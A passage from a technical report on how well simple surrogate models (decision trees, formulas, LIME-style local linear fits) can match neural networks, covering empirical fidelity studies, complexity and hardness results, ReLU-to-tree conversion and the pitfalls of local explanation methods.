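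ProtoSurE gave the same label as the language model 89.6% of the time, on average, across four language models and four datasets. Agreement with three of the models ranged from 70.2% to 98.6%. On hotel reviews, ProtoSurE reached 96.5% agreement with one model after only 128 examples.

This is a much better match than n-gram rules achieved, but the task was also much easier. The language models only had to choose from a fixed set of labels, and an accurate classifier would usually agree with them on a clearly positive hotel review. The surrogate is also only partly a simple model, since it used up to 4,000 prototypes and measured similarity with a pretrained text encoder, a neural network that itself needs explaining.

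A language model can also write the surrogate. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (November 2026), Liu and Yang had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra study models that predicted death or disability after a stroke from 25 clinical inputs. It could send each model data for made-up patients and see the predictions, but not the model's internals. From these queries it wrote a formula made of weighted inputs, terms that apply only above a threshold, and products of two inputs.

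Liu and Yang used 32 target models. Eight were ordinary models of four kinds, and the other 24 were copies with a planted flaw, such as predicting too low a risk for one group of patients. For comparison, an analyst's surrogate was a standard formula fitted to each model's outputs. The table shows the average difference from the target in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p.

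| Target | Language model's surrogate | Analyst's surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.010 | 0.077 |
| Additive model with some interactions | 0.085 | 0.155 |
| Boosted trees | 0.141 | 0.209 |
| Neural network | 0.269 | 0.302 |
| All 32 models | 0.126 | 0.186 |

For a patient whose risk is about 50%, a difference of 0.126 is about 3 percentage points and 0.269 is about 7. The overall average therefore makes the result for neural networks look better than it was. Neural networks were the hardest models to match, and the language model's relative advantage over the analyst was smallest for them. Its surrogates for networks had an R² of 0.94, compared with 0.93 for the analyst's. Access to the weights of two networks barely changed the result. The language model's formulas were also longer, with a median of 128 terms compared with 42 for the analyst's.

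These networks were small, with at most two hidden layers of 32 units, and they ranked patients by risk slightly worse than logistic regression did. The study therefore can't show how well such a surrogate would match a network that had learned something simpler models miss.

The language model also had to list each target's faults, and it found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. A script that Liu and Yang wrote to detect the three kinds of flaw found all 24 planted flaws. Fifteen percent of the language model's checkable reports described problems that Liu and Yang could not find in the target.

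### Is the type of input what matters?

The table below lists the results for neural networks. Except in the last row, the match is the share of inputs on which the simple model and the network gave the same answer.

| Study | Input | Surrogate or student | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craven and Shavlik | Tables, 13–64 features | Tree, 9–12 questions | 86–96% |
| Frosst and Hinton | Measurements of letters | Soft tree, 9 levels | 77–85% |
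| Frosst and Hinton | Images of digits | Soft tree, 8 levels | 96–98% |
| Stanton and colleagues | Photographs, 100 classes | Identical 20-layer network | 77% |
| Nguyen | Stories, next token | Fixed n-gram procedure | 57% |
| Nguyen | Wikipedia, next token | Fixed n-gram procedure | 44% |
| Wei and colleagues | Texts, fixed labels | Up to 4,000 prototypes and an encoder | 70–99% |
| Liu and Yang | Table, 25 clinical inputs | Long formula | R² of 0.94 |

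Surrogates matched networks worst on open-ended text and photographs, as the pattern predicts, and mostly did well on small tables. But they did badly on the Letter data, which are a table, and well on images of digits. Eshbaugh's linear surrogates also fell short on tables, reproducing only about 70% of the variance in the outputs of small networks trained on concrete and house-value data. The surrogate of Tredowicz and colleagues did well on images when it modelled one class at a time, except when classes were similar.

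The number of possible answers fits several of these results better than the type of input does, with lower agreement where there were more answers. The digit network chose among 10 classes, the letter networks among 26, the photograph networks among 100 and Nguyen's transformers among about 33,000 tokens. The results of Wei and colleagues fit this pattern too. For each language model whose results they list separately, agreement was higher on both sets of reviews, where the label is positive or negative, than on the two datasets that sort texts by subject. The comparison is rough because the studies also differ in their surrogates, networks and task difficulty, and none of them varied only the number of answers.

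Evidence is most limited for the cases where surrogates would be most useful. The good results on tabular data mostly involved small networks, and the student networks trained on photographs were not designed to be readable. For language models, the high scores come from tasks where the model chooses a label, and the test on open-ended text used models far smaller than today's leading ones. Few of the studies report how closely a model trained without the target network's outputs would have agreed with the target.

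By the mid-1990s, researchers had found several good surrogates for small networks trained on tabular data. But few good readable surrogates have been found for networks that write text, where the best fixed procedure described here failed to match more than four in ten of a small model's choices.

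## Could a small model match a network even in principle?

The low scores among these results could mean that the fitting was poor or that no good surrogate of that size exists. For some functions, no small tree comes close. The standard example is parity, the function that returns whether the number of ones among n bits (each 0 or 1) is odd.

### Parity defeats small trees

Suppose a network computes the parity of n bits, and all 2ⁿ inputs are equally likely. The surrogate is a decision tree that tests one bit at a time.

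When the tree reaches a leaf after fewer than n questions, at least one bit is still unknown, and flipping that bit changes the parity. The inputs that reach the leaf therefore form pairs, one odd and one even, so either label is right for exactly half of them. Every leaf of a tree with depth below n is like this, so the tree agrees with the network on exactly 50% of inputs. For 20 bits, a tree 19 questions deep can have 524,288 leaves and still do no better than a model that always gives the same answer.

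Only a leaf at full depth can do better. It holds a single input, and it can label that input correctly. If the tree has m such leaves, they cover a share m/2ⁿ of the inputs, and the tree is right about half of the rest. Its agreement is therefore at most

m/2ⁿ + ½(1 − m/2ⁿ) = ½ + m/2ⁿ⁺¹

With 20 bits and 1,000 leaves, this comes to 50.05%. Reaching 90% would take about 839,000 leaves.

A neural network can compute parity exactly with n threshold units, which output 1 if their weighted sum reaches a set level and 0 otherwise. Every unit adds up all the bits. The first outputs 1 if the sum is at least 1, the second if it is at least 2, and so on. The network's output is the first unit minus the second plus the third, continuing with alternating signs. If five bits are ones, the first five units are on and the output is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, for odd. If four are ones, the output is 0. For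 20 bits, the network has 20 units and 440 weights and constants. (ReLUs work too, with output weights of 1, −2, 2, −2 and so on.)

If the tree can test the sum of the bits, for example whether at least 11 of them are ones, it needs a depth of five to agree with the network on every input. The sum of 20 bits has 21 possible values, and neighbouring values have opposite parity, so each value needs its own leaf. A tree has at most 16 leaves at depth four and 32 at depth five.

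The kinds of tests a surrogate can use therefore matter as much as its size. A tree can have low fidelity because it lacks the right feature, even if the network computes something simple. TREPAN already allowed a wider range of tests than most, because its "at least m of these n conditions" splits can express a test on the sum.

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, tries to state a limit that does not depend on vocabulary. Rao measures a function's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it, and proves that a surrogate simpler than its target must differ from it on at least one input. If the surrogate matched the target everywhere, it would be the same function, so its shortest program would have the same length. The theorem is a weak limit, because it allows a surrogate that is wrong about only one input in a billion. Parity is also very simple by this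 measure, since a one-line program computes it.

Rao also shows that a much simpler function cannot closely approximate one with random outputs. Neural networks usually compute functions that are far from random. Listing random yes-or-no outputs for every 20-bit input takes about a million bits, while the parity network's 440 numbers take about 14,000 bits at 32 bits each. A network's weights are already a short description of what it computes, though not one that people can read.

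### When does a shallow tree exist?

*A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) examines which functions shallow trees can approximate with a given vocabulary. The functions give yes-or-no answers, and the paper uses two definitions.

- A target is approximable if, for every evaluation distribution and every permitted error above zero, some finite tree of allowed questions stays within that error.
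- A target is interpretable if, in addition, some formula limits the depth of the tree using only the permitted error. The same formula must work for every distribution, at least once the permitted error is small enough.

The main theorem concerns vocabularies with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the questions can divide in every possible way. This includes thresholds on single features and on weighted sums, if the number of features is fixed. Exactly one of the following is then true:

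1. The target is not approximable.
2. The target is approximable but not interpretable, so accurate trees exist but no formula limits their depth.
3. A single constant limits the depth for every distribution and every permitted error.

Bressan and colleagues illustrate these cases with a ball, which in two dimensions is a disc. The target outputs "yes" for points inside the disc. If the tree can split only on the horizontal coordinate, it can't distinguish the centre from a point far above it, so the disc is not approximable. If the tree can test which side of any straight line a point lies on, it can approximate the disc to any accuracy, but the number of lines it may need has no limit because the inputs can be concentrated ever closer to the curved edge.

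The disc becomes interpretable if there is a gap just outside its edge where no inputs fall. A polygon then fits inside the gap, and a tree can check its sides one at a time. The corners of a regular k-sided polygon drawn around a disc of radius 1 are 1/cos(π/k) from the centre, so eight sides are enough for a gap of 10% of the radius, 23 for a gap of 1%, and 71 for a gap of 0.1%. These numbers don't depend on how the inputs are distributed outside the gap.

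Surprisingly, nothing lies between the last two cases. No target needs trees that grow slowly as the permitted error shrinks, because even a weak guarantee on depth implies that some constant depth is enough for any permitted error. Suppose that for every distribution, some tree of depth d has an error of at most 40%, which is slightly better than guessing. The argument then has three steps.

1. Imagine a game in which one player picks an input, the other picks a tree, and the second player wins if the tree is right. For any announced mixture of inputs, the second player has a tree that wins at least 60% of the time. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the second player could announce a mixture first instead. So there is one random mixture of trees that is right with a probability of at least 60% on every single input.
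2. Draw many trees from this mixture and let them vote. With enough trees, the majority is right on every input at once. The number of trees needed depends on the vocabulary, on d and on the 60%, but not on the distribution or the permitted error. (This holds for any finite set of inputs, and a sampling argument extends it to a whole distribution with as small an error as desired.)
3. Combine the voters into one tree by attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. With r voters, the depth is at most r × d.

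If there is no such guarantee, then for every depth there is a distribution on which all trees of that depth fail. Mixing these distributions gives one on which any proposed formula fails.

In this theorem, "interpretable" means only that some constant limits the tree's depth, and that constant can be huge. If the vote combines 1,000 trees of depth 3, the single tree that replaces them could be 3,000 questions deep. Parity on 20 bits also counts as interpretable, because a tree can compute any function of 20 bits by asking at most 20 questions, but the tree for parity has about a million leaves.

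Bressan and colleagues don't account for how hard it is to find the tree. They also assume nothing about the distribution, which can make the theorem too pessimistic in practice. The disc without a gap fails only because some distributions concentrate near its edge, and a lender's applicants might not be distributed that way.

### Finding a small tree that exists

Suppose now that a small decision tree matches the target perfectly. Whoever builds the surrogate can run the target on any input, as TREPAN does, and can draw examples from the evaluation distribution. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023) proved in *Properly Learning Decision Trees with Queries Is NP-Hard* that finding a tree as small as the smallest exact one is still NP-hard. A fast method for finding one would give fast methods for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists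 think that is impossible.

The result holds even if the tree may disagree with the target on a small, fixed share of inputs. It also holds if the algorithm receives a full description of the distribution and the target, with the target already written as a (possibly larger) tree. The problem is therefore hard even when the target's internals are known.

The proof uses networks in the everyday sense of points joined by lines. A vertex cover is a set of points that includes at least one end of every line, and finding the smallest cover is NP-hard. Koch and colleagues define a function that takes one bit per point, showing whether that point is marked, and outputs "yes" only if the marked points are exactly the two ends of some line. A tree can check the points in a cover first, because if none of them is marked, the output must be "no". A smaller cover therefore allows a smaller tree. Koch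 and colleagues enlarge the function until the size of the cover largely determines the size of the tree, so anyone who could find the smallest tree could also tell how small a cover can be. They then identify a small set of inputs that is enough to force the tree to be large, so the problem remains hard even if the tree only has to approximate the function.

Koch, Strassle and Tan (2024) showed in *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* that finding a closely matching decision tree remains hard even if it may have twice as many leaves as the smallest possible one, or any other constant multiple. This assumes that NP ≠ RP, meaning that some problems in NP have no fast randomised algorithm of a certain reliable kind. Under stronger assumptions about the difficulty of SAT, the problem of satisfying a set of logical conditions, the result extends to factors that grow with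 the size of the tree. For each factor, the proof covers only errors below some fixed level, so it does not rule out fast methods for users who would accept a looser match.

In 1989, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and David Haussler published the best general method known for finding a tree that is allowed to be larger than the smallest one. If there are n features and the smallest tree has s leaves, the method can produce a tree with around n^(log s) leaves. For 64 features and a smallest tree of 16 leaves, that is 64⁴, or about 17 million leaves (with base-2 logarithms and ignoring constants).

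Other readable models have similar problems. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), a survey, cites Vitaly Feldman's result on formulas in disjunctive normal form, which are in effect lists of if-then rules. If NP ≠ RP, no fast algorithm can always learn such a formula in that same form, even with queries. A comparison for targets that small trees can compute shows that the difficulty comes partly from requiring a readable form.

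| What the learner can use | Output must be a nearly smallest tree | Output can take any form |
|---|---|---|
| Random examples only | Hard | Hard |
| Examples and queries | Hard | Fast methods exist |

The "hard" in the right-hand column comes from *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (2026), which assumes that a problem used in cryptography is hard to solve. The fast methods that query the target, meaning they run it on inputs they choose, output more complicated formulas instead of trees. Queries therefore help, but a surrogate that has to be a small tree loses much of that advantage.

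These are all worst-case results, and the input distribution again makes a large difference. Koch and colleagues contrast their 2023 theorem with a 2022 query algorithm that finds small trees in almost polynomial time if all inputs are equally likely. Ordinary tree-growing methods may also do well on ordinary problems. Under their assumptions, the theorems rule out only a fast method that finds a small tree whenever one exists.

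### Every ReLU network is a tree

For one large family of networks, those with ReLU units, a tree with perfect fidelity can be built directly from the weights. Once we know which units are on and which output zero, the rest of the network is just weighted sums, which combine into a single linear function of the inputs.

Suppose the unit from the beginning of this report, whose sum is 0.2 × income − 0.5 × debt + 1, feeds its output u into a second ReLU unit whose sum is 2u − 4. The second unit's output is the applicant's score. The equivalent tree first checks whether the first unit's sum is positive.

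- If it is not, u is 0, the second sum is −4 and the score is 0.
- If it is, the second sum equals 0.4 × income − debt − 2. The tree asks whether this is positive. If so, it is the score, and otherwise the score is 0.

For an income of 50 and a debt of 10, both the tree and the network give 8. Two units could produce four combinations of on and off, but the second unit can't be on when the first is off, so the tree has three leaves.

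The same procedure works for any number of units. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) describes it for several kinds of network, and *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) gives a formal proof for feedforward ReLU networks, in which signals only move forward through the layers. The tree uses one test per hidden unit, so a network with N hidden units becomes a tree of depth N with up to 2ᴺ leaves, each holding a linear function. Under the definition of Bressan and colleagues, every ReLU network with a yes-or-no output is therefore interpretable by trees that test weighted sums, whatever its size.

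Small networks can give manageable trees. Aytekin trained a network with four hidden units to compute y = x². Its tree had 16 leaves, and removing impossible branches left 5. The tree's pieces are not mirror images, which shows that the network had not learned the symmetry of the curve. The tree also shows that beyond the outermost boundaries, at −1.16 and 1, the network continues in a straight line while the true curve bends away. A network for separating two interlocking half-moons grew more when converted to a tree, from 15 parameters to 39.

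The number of branches quickly becomes unmanageable in larger networks. Aytekin notes that 64 units in the first layer produce 2⁶⁴ branches before any pruning. How many remain after pruning depends on the number of inputs. Each first-layer unit divides the input space with a straight cut (a line if there are two inputs), and the remaining branches correspond to the regions between the cuts. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) gives the standard formula for the number of regions. For m cuts in general position and n inputs, it is the sum of the binomial coefficients C(m, 0), C(m, 1) and so on up to C(m, n). For a single layer of 64 units, the formula gives the following.

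| Inputs | Regions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65 |
| 2 | 2,081 |
| 10 | about 184 billion |
| 64 or more | 2⁶⁴, or about 18 quintillion |

The tree is so much larger because a network uses the same units in every region, while a tree stores each branch separately. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) uses this sharing of units to train large trees in compact form, where M units are enough to represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves.

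Even a small tree of this kind would be hard to read, because each question is a weighted sum of all the inputs, which for a small picture means hundreds of pixels. The conversion also depends on the network being made of linear pieces. With smooth activation functions, Aytekin's tree needs infinitely many branches at a single unit. The attention layers of transformers are not made of linear pieces either, so exact conversion to a finite tree of this kind is not available for today's language models.

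### Are real networks simpler than the worst case?

Parity and the hardness proofs show that a network can compute functions that a small model can't match, but training may rarely produce such functions. The ten-question trees agreed with networks on up to 96% of cases, which suggests that at least some trained networks are simple enough for a small model to match closely.

Hanin and Rolnick give a more general reason to expect this. Later layers can in theory multiply the number of regions, because their cuts bend wherever they meet an earlier one. *Uncertainty Quantification for Sparse Deep Learning* (2020) quotes a formula by Guido Montúfar and colleagues for how many regions a well-chosen set of weights can create. For two inputs and three layers of 32 units, it gives about 35 million. Hanin and Rolnick proved that, under reasonable conditions on the weights, the average number of regions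 in a given area does not grow exponentially with depth. Their estimate for the total is about

(number of units)ⁿ / n!

where n is the number of inputs. For the same 96 units and two inputs, this is 96²/2, or 4,608.

Hanin and Rolnick then tried to increase the number of regions by training the network to memorise random labels for random points, a task where having many regions helps. The number rose by no more than a small factor, whatever the learning rate. They explain that a unit creates many regions only if its weighted sum crosses zero many times as the input changes. That requires very large or finely coordinated weights, which ordinary training seems unlikely to find.

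This is good evidence that training does not fully exploit depth, but weaker evidence that a small surrogate could match the network. Even 4,608 regions are far too many to read. The estimate also grows steeply with the number of inputs, and if there are at least as many inputs as units, the proven limit rises to 2 to the power of the number of units. For images of digits, Hanin and Rolnick counted regions only along lines and flat slices through the input space, so low counts there do not rule out an enormous total.

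However, the number of regions can exaggerate how complex a surrogate has to be. Neighbouring regions may hold almost the same linear function, and a surrogate that only needs to match decisions can merge all the regions that lead to the same one. Maratea and Ferone (2021) argue in *Pitfalls of Local Explainability in Complex Black-Box Models* that engineers now routinely use millions of parameters for problems that need far fewer, so a network's size is a poor guide to the size of the smallest adequate model. But they add that even this smallest model may be too large for people to use. Their rule of thumb puts the limit at around a hundred parameters.

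Checking whether a particular network is simple is also hard, as Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) show in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*. Researchers disagree on what counts as a linear region. The paper identifies six definitions, and one example network with six hidden units has 3, 4, 5 or 7 regions depending on which is used. Under all six, counting the regions exactly is intractable for networks with a single hidden layer, given a standard assumption. A network with only one region is a linear model, but deciding whether a network with two or more hidden layers has more than one region is NP-hard.

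In practice, people can fit a linear model to a sample of the network's outputs, as Eshbaugh did, and see how well it matches. This only shows whether the network is nearly linear on the sampled inputs. The network could still behave entirely differently in a region the sample misses.

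## Do explanations of single predictions avoid the problem?

Someone who asks for an explanation often wants to know about one decision, not the whole model. A local surrogate has to match the target only near that one input, which is easier than matching it everywhere. A ReLU network, for example, is linear within each of its regions, so a linear surrogate fitted inside one region can match it exactly there. But if the network scores loan applicants, the region may be so small that it contains only one of them, and a refused applicant can't use an explanation that holds only there to learn what a higher income would have changed. To be useful, a local surrogate has to cover a larger region, where it can fail in the same ways as a global one.

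### How LIME explains one prediction

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, is the best-known way to build a local surrogate. Suppose a spam filter gives an email a 90% probability of being spam. LIME describes the email as a list of its words and then takes five steps:

1. Make variants of the email by deleting words at random.
2. Run the filter on each variant and record its output.
3. Give each variant a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is a chosen width, called the bandwidth. A variant at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one at twice that distance has a weight of 0.02.
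4. Fit a linear model to the filter's outputs, minimising the sum of weight × (filter's output − surrogate's output)². The model may use only a few words, so LIME first selects them with the lasso, a kind of regression that pushes small coefficients to zero.
5. Read the coefficients. A large positive one means that the word's presence raises the probability of spam.

For images, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words.

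The method can reveal serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of test cases, but in one explanation the influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. People could see that this classifier was untrustworthy without knowing the exact coefficients.

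Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledged that if the target is highly nonlinear even near the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested measuring how well the explanation fits the target on the variants and showing the result to the user, but this helps only if the variants come from the right neighbourhood.

### How near is near enough?

Take the target x³ and explain its output at x = 0 with a straight line, fitted to inputs spread evenly from −h to h. By symmetry the best line passes through the origin. Its slope is the mean of x × x³ divided by the mean of x²:

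(h⁴/5) / (h²/3) = 3h²/5

| h | Slope | R² | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.006 | 0.84 | 0.00015 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 0.84 | 1.2 |

Doubling the width of the neighbourhood quadruples the slope, but R² is 0.84 at every width, so it can't be used to choose between neighbourhoods. The typical error does change with width, but it is always smallest for the narrowest neighbourhood. As the width shrinks to zero, the slope approaches the derivative at 0, which is 0, so the explanation becomes that x has no effect. This is correct for tiny changes in x, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what happens if x rises to 2.

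Zero is an awkward point for this function. At x = 1, where the derivative is 3, a line fitted within 0.1 of the point has a slope of 3.006 and an R² of 0.997. Narrowing the neighbourhood works well there, but the user still has to decide how large a change the explanation should cover.

### What LIME's coefficients measure

*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analysed how LIME's version for tabular data explains an easy target, a linear function. This version divides each feature into four bins that hold equal shares of the training data. To make a variant, LIME picks a random bin for every feature and a random value within that bin. The surrogate has one yes-or-no input per feature, which records whether the variant's value lies in the same bin as the explained input's value.

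With enough variants, each of the surrogate's coefficients is proportional to the target's coefficient for that feature, and features that the target ignores get a coefficient of about zero. But the ratio between the two coefficients differs from feature to feature. For the target 10x₁ − 10x₂, the theory gives coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, although the two features matter equally. When Garreau and von Luxburg changed the bandwidth from 1 to 0.53, x₂ disappeared from the explanation. They also showed that the surrogate is generally wrong even for the input being explained, and found no principled way to choose the bandwidth.

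That analysis simplified how LIME draws and weights variants. In a follow-up on the default version, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) found that when the target is linear, the number of bins can make LIME give a feature it uses a coefficient of zero, but the bandwidth cannot. LIME's coefficient is the target's coefficient multiplied by a difference, which is the feature's average value in the input's bin minus the mean of the other bins' averages. Suppose the target's coefficient is 1, the feature's values are evenly spread from −10 to 10, and the input has a value of 1.

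- With four bins, the input's bin runs from 0 to 5 and averages 2.5. The other bins average −0.8, so LIME's coefficient is 3.3.
- With five bins, the input's bin runs from −2 to 2. Both averages are 0, so LIME's coefficient is 0.

A coefficient of zero is defensible if it means that the value is about average and so doesn't push the output up or down. But neither the target nor the input changed between the two explanations. For nonlinear targets the bandwidth matters again, and in a test on wine data one coefficient changed sign as the bandwidth grew.

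Binning also gives all inputs in the same bins the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. In the loan example, four equal bins put incomes of 75 to 100 together and debts of 25 to 37.5 together. If all variants have equal weight, each coefficient is 4/3 of the difference between the approval rate in the bin and the overall rate of 30%. The approval rate is 64% in the income bin and 10% in the debt bin, so the coefficients are 0.45 for income and −0.27 for debt. An applicant who earns 95 and owes 30 therefore gets the same explanation as one who earns 80 and owes 30. The surrogate's output is 0.44 for both, but the network approves the applicant who earns 95, whatever the debt, and refuses the one who earns 80.

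LIME is not very local with its default settings for tables. Garreau and von Luxburg give the default bandwidth as √(0.75d) for d features, which means that a variant that differs from the explained input in every bin still has a weight of 0.51, compared with 1 for a variant in all the same bins. With ten features and four bins each, only about one variant in a million falls into all the same bins, and LIME draws only 5,000 by default.

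A narrower bandwidth would give distant variants less weight, but it would also leave fewer to learn from. *GLIME* (2023) proves an upper bound on the number of variants LIME needs for stable coefficients when it switches features on and off at random. This bound grows more than sixteenfold with each added feature, though fewer variants may be enough in practice.

### Different methods use different neighbourhoods

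Other ways of explaining single predictions involve the same choice, often without the user noticing. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) showed in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight popular methods all amount to fitting a linear model near the input. The methods differ in the neighbourhood they use and in how they measure error.

| Methods | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|
| LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion | The input with some features switched off |
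| C-LIME, SmoothGrad | The input with random noise added |
| Vanilla Gradients | The same, as the noise shrinks to nothing |
| Integrated Gradients | The input scaled down towards zero |
| Gradient × Input | The same, as the scaling shrinks to nothing |

Two methods can therefore disagree about a prediction without either being wrong. Suppose the target model computes 3x₁ + x₂ and the input is x₁ = 1, x₂ = 10. Methods that add noise measure how sensitive the output is to each feature, and give 3 and 1. Methods that switch features off measure how much each feature adds to the output, and give 3 and 10, so they rank the features in the opposite order.

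Han and colleagues also prove that no explanation is best for all neighbourhoods. If every linear surrogate has an error of at least δ at some input, then even a surrogate that fits its own neighbourhood well will fail in a neighbourhood that includes an input where its error is that large. The exception is a linear target, for which δ is zero and one explanation can hold everywhere.

The proof allows the bad neighbourhood to include inputs that nobody would care about, so by itself it doesn't show a conflict between reasonable neighbourhoods. An experiment by Han and colleagues gives better evidence of one. They explained a network that predicted countries' life expectancy from 20 features, then changed the features that each method rated least important. If a method is good, this should barely change the prediction. Which method did best depended largely on how they changed the features.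 LIME was among the best when they set them to zero, while SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients were best when they added noise.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what someone can learn about the target's other outputs from an explanation of one output. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of outputs on other inputs that the prediction alone left possible. Gradients are uninformative if the target is known only to be differentiable, because such a function can have any slope at one point and behave entirely differently a tiny distance away. They become informative if there are known limits on the slope and on how fast it changes. SHAP is informative for decision trees only if their depth is limited.

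Günther and colleagues count LIME among the variants of gradient methods, but LIME samples a whole region, so their theorem about gradients does not establish whether its explanations are informative. The results also show only what could happen, and a trained network may be much smoother than the worst function allowed. Still, people turn to local explanations because the target is too complex for a global surrogate, and these explanations are guaranteed to be informative only if the target is known to be simple in some other way.

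### The worst fit can be at the explained input

Burger tested how a local surrogate's error varies with distance. The model to be explained was a small network that separated two interlocking half-moons of points. Burger picked 50 inputs for which the network gave a nearly even probability, between 49% and 51%, and added random noise to each to make 3,000 variants. The surrogate was a logistic regression fitted to the network's outputs on these variants, and Burger tested it on 4,500 new variants. The error is the mean squared difference between the two models' probabilities.

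| Distance from the explained input | Share of variants | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 |
| All distances | 100% | 0.0536 |

The surrogate's error was twice as large close to the explained input as it was overall. Its skill, measured against a constant prediction, was 0.74 overall but only 0.26 in the region closest to the input. At the explained inputs themselves, its probability differed from the network's by 0.19 on average, which is like giving 31% or 69% where the network gave 50%.

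This probably happened because most variants were far from the explained input and so dominated both the fit and the score. Burger's design made this likely, because the noise had a standard deviation of 1, equal to the radius of each half-moon, and every explained input lay on the boundary between the classes. A narrower neighbourhood might well have fitted better, but the overall score did not show that this one was too wide.

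### Variants that could not exist

A surrogate learns from the target's outputs on the variants, including variants that could not describe a real person. Burger made variants of 250 US census records, using age, education, capital gains, capital losses and weekly working hours. When Burger added independent random noise to each feature, 72.9% of the variants broke a physical constraint. Most had a negative capital gain or loss, neither of which can be below zero. If both are zero in the original record, the noise has a one-in-two chance of making each negative, so at least one is negative in three quarters of the variants.

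Noise that preserved the correlations between features did no better, at 73.2%. Drawing variants from the 150 most similar real records produced no violations.

These percentages were not measured on LIME. In a test on six features that did not include capital gains or losses, LIME's own sampler broke a physical constraint in only 0.2% of variants. About 5% of its variants fell outside the range of the training data.

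LIME can also produce unlikely combinations of values, because it draws each numerical feature independently even if two features almost always move together. When Burger applied independent noise to two such measurements from breast-cancer data, mean radius and mean perimeter, 66% of the variants were unusual compared with real cases. Preserving the correlation reduced this to 12%, but it made almost no difference for a weakly correlated pair.

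Burger doesn't treat odd variants as proof of a bad surrogate, since someone may want to know how a model would behave in a hypothetical case. Odd variants are a problem when the user thinks the explanation is about realistic applicants.

### The same fit with different coefficients

Burger then tested whether the choice of variants affects the explanation. The target was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, trained on six features of the census data. For each of 250 people, Burger drew variants from similar real records and fitted a surrogate with LIME's procedure. Burger repeated the fit with other variants, some made by shuffling feature values between records to break the links between features. The error is the mean squared difference between the surrogate and the target on 50 similar real records. The middle column shows how often the feature with the largest coefficient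 changed.

| Source of variants | Top feature changed | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Similar records | (reference) | 0.0064 |
| Similar records, drawn again | 8.0% | 0.0064 |
| Numerical features shuffled | 16.4% | 0.0064 |
| Categories shuffled | 17.6% | 0.0066 |
| All features shuffled | 20.4% | 0.0066 |
| LIME's own sampler | 90.0% | 0.0172 |

Shuffling all the features changed the top feature for a fifth of the people but barely affected the error. Some of that is chance, because a fresh draw from the same records changed the top feature for 8%. Even so, a user who compared only the fidelity scores would have had almost no basis for choosing between explanations with different main reasons.

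With LIME's own sampler, unlike the others, fidelity fell too. That sampler differs from the others in several ways, including how widely it spreads the variants, so Burger does not attribute the loss to a single cause.

Burger's comparison shows that coefficients differ, but not which ones are right. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) built target models as sums of separate terms so that they could calculate each term's true contribution and check explanations against it. They tested LIME, SHAP and three other methods on 2,000 artificial formulas. Errors grew with the number of features and with terms that combined several features.

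They also explained additive neural networks trained on three real tabular datasets, and measured the cosine distance between each explanation and the true contributions. This distance is 0 if the two point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. SHAP's average distance was 0.001 on each dataset, while LIME's ranged from 0.06 to 0.19. So local methods can get contributions right, at least when the target has the form that the method assumes. But methods that predicted the target's output well did not reliably give faithful contributions. Across the datasets and types of target, the rank correlation between predictive accuracy and faithfulness ranged from 0.20 to 1.00.

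### Better sampling and nonlinear surrogates

Some of these faults come from LIME's way of sampling, and other methods reduce them. LEMON, from 2023, creates each variant by moving from the explained input in a random direction, by a random distance up to a set limit. All its variants are therefore in the neighbourhood, whereas LIME draws from the whole range of the data and gives distant variants less weight.

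*Beyond Linear Surrogates*, by Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, combines LEMON's sampling with a nonlinear surrogate. The method, HF-LIME, uses hinge functions, which are zero up to a threshold and then rise in a straight line, like a ReLU. A sum of hinges is a line with bends in it, and products of hinges can represent interactions between features.

The comparison covered five datasets, three kinds of target model and six neighbourhood widths. On average, LEMON's typical error was 47% lower than LIME's and HF-LIME's was 65% lower, so most of the improvement came with better sampling. HF-LIME's error was 32% lower than LEMON's. This reduction was largest for random forests, about 47%, and smaller for neural networks, about 23%. LEMON matched the neural network better than HF-LIME did for two of the 30 combinations of dataset and width.

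The most accurate explanations also had the narrowest scope. For the network trained on diabetes data, HF-LIME's typical error was 0.001 at the smallest width and 0.185 at the largest. Both methods generate variants equally far in every direction, regardless of correlations between features, so they can still produce data for people who could not exist.

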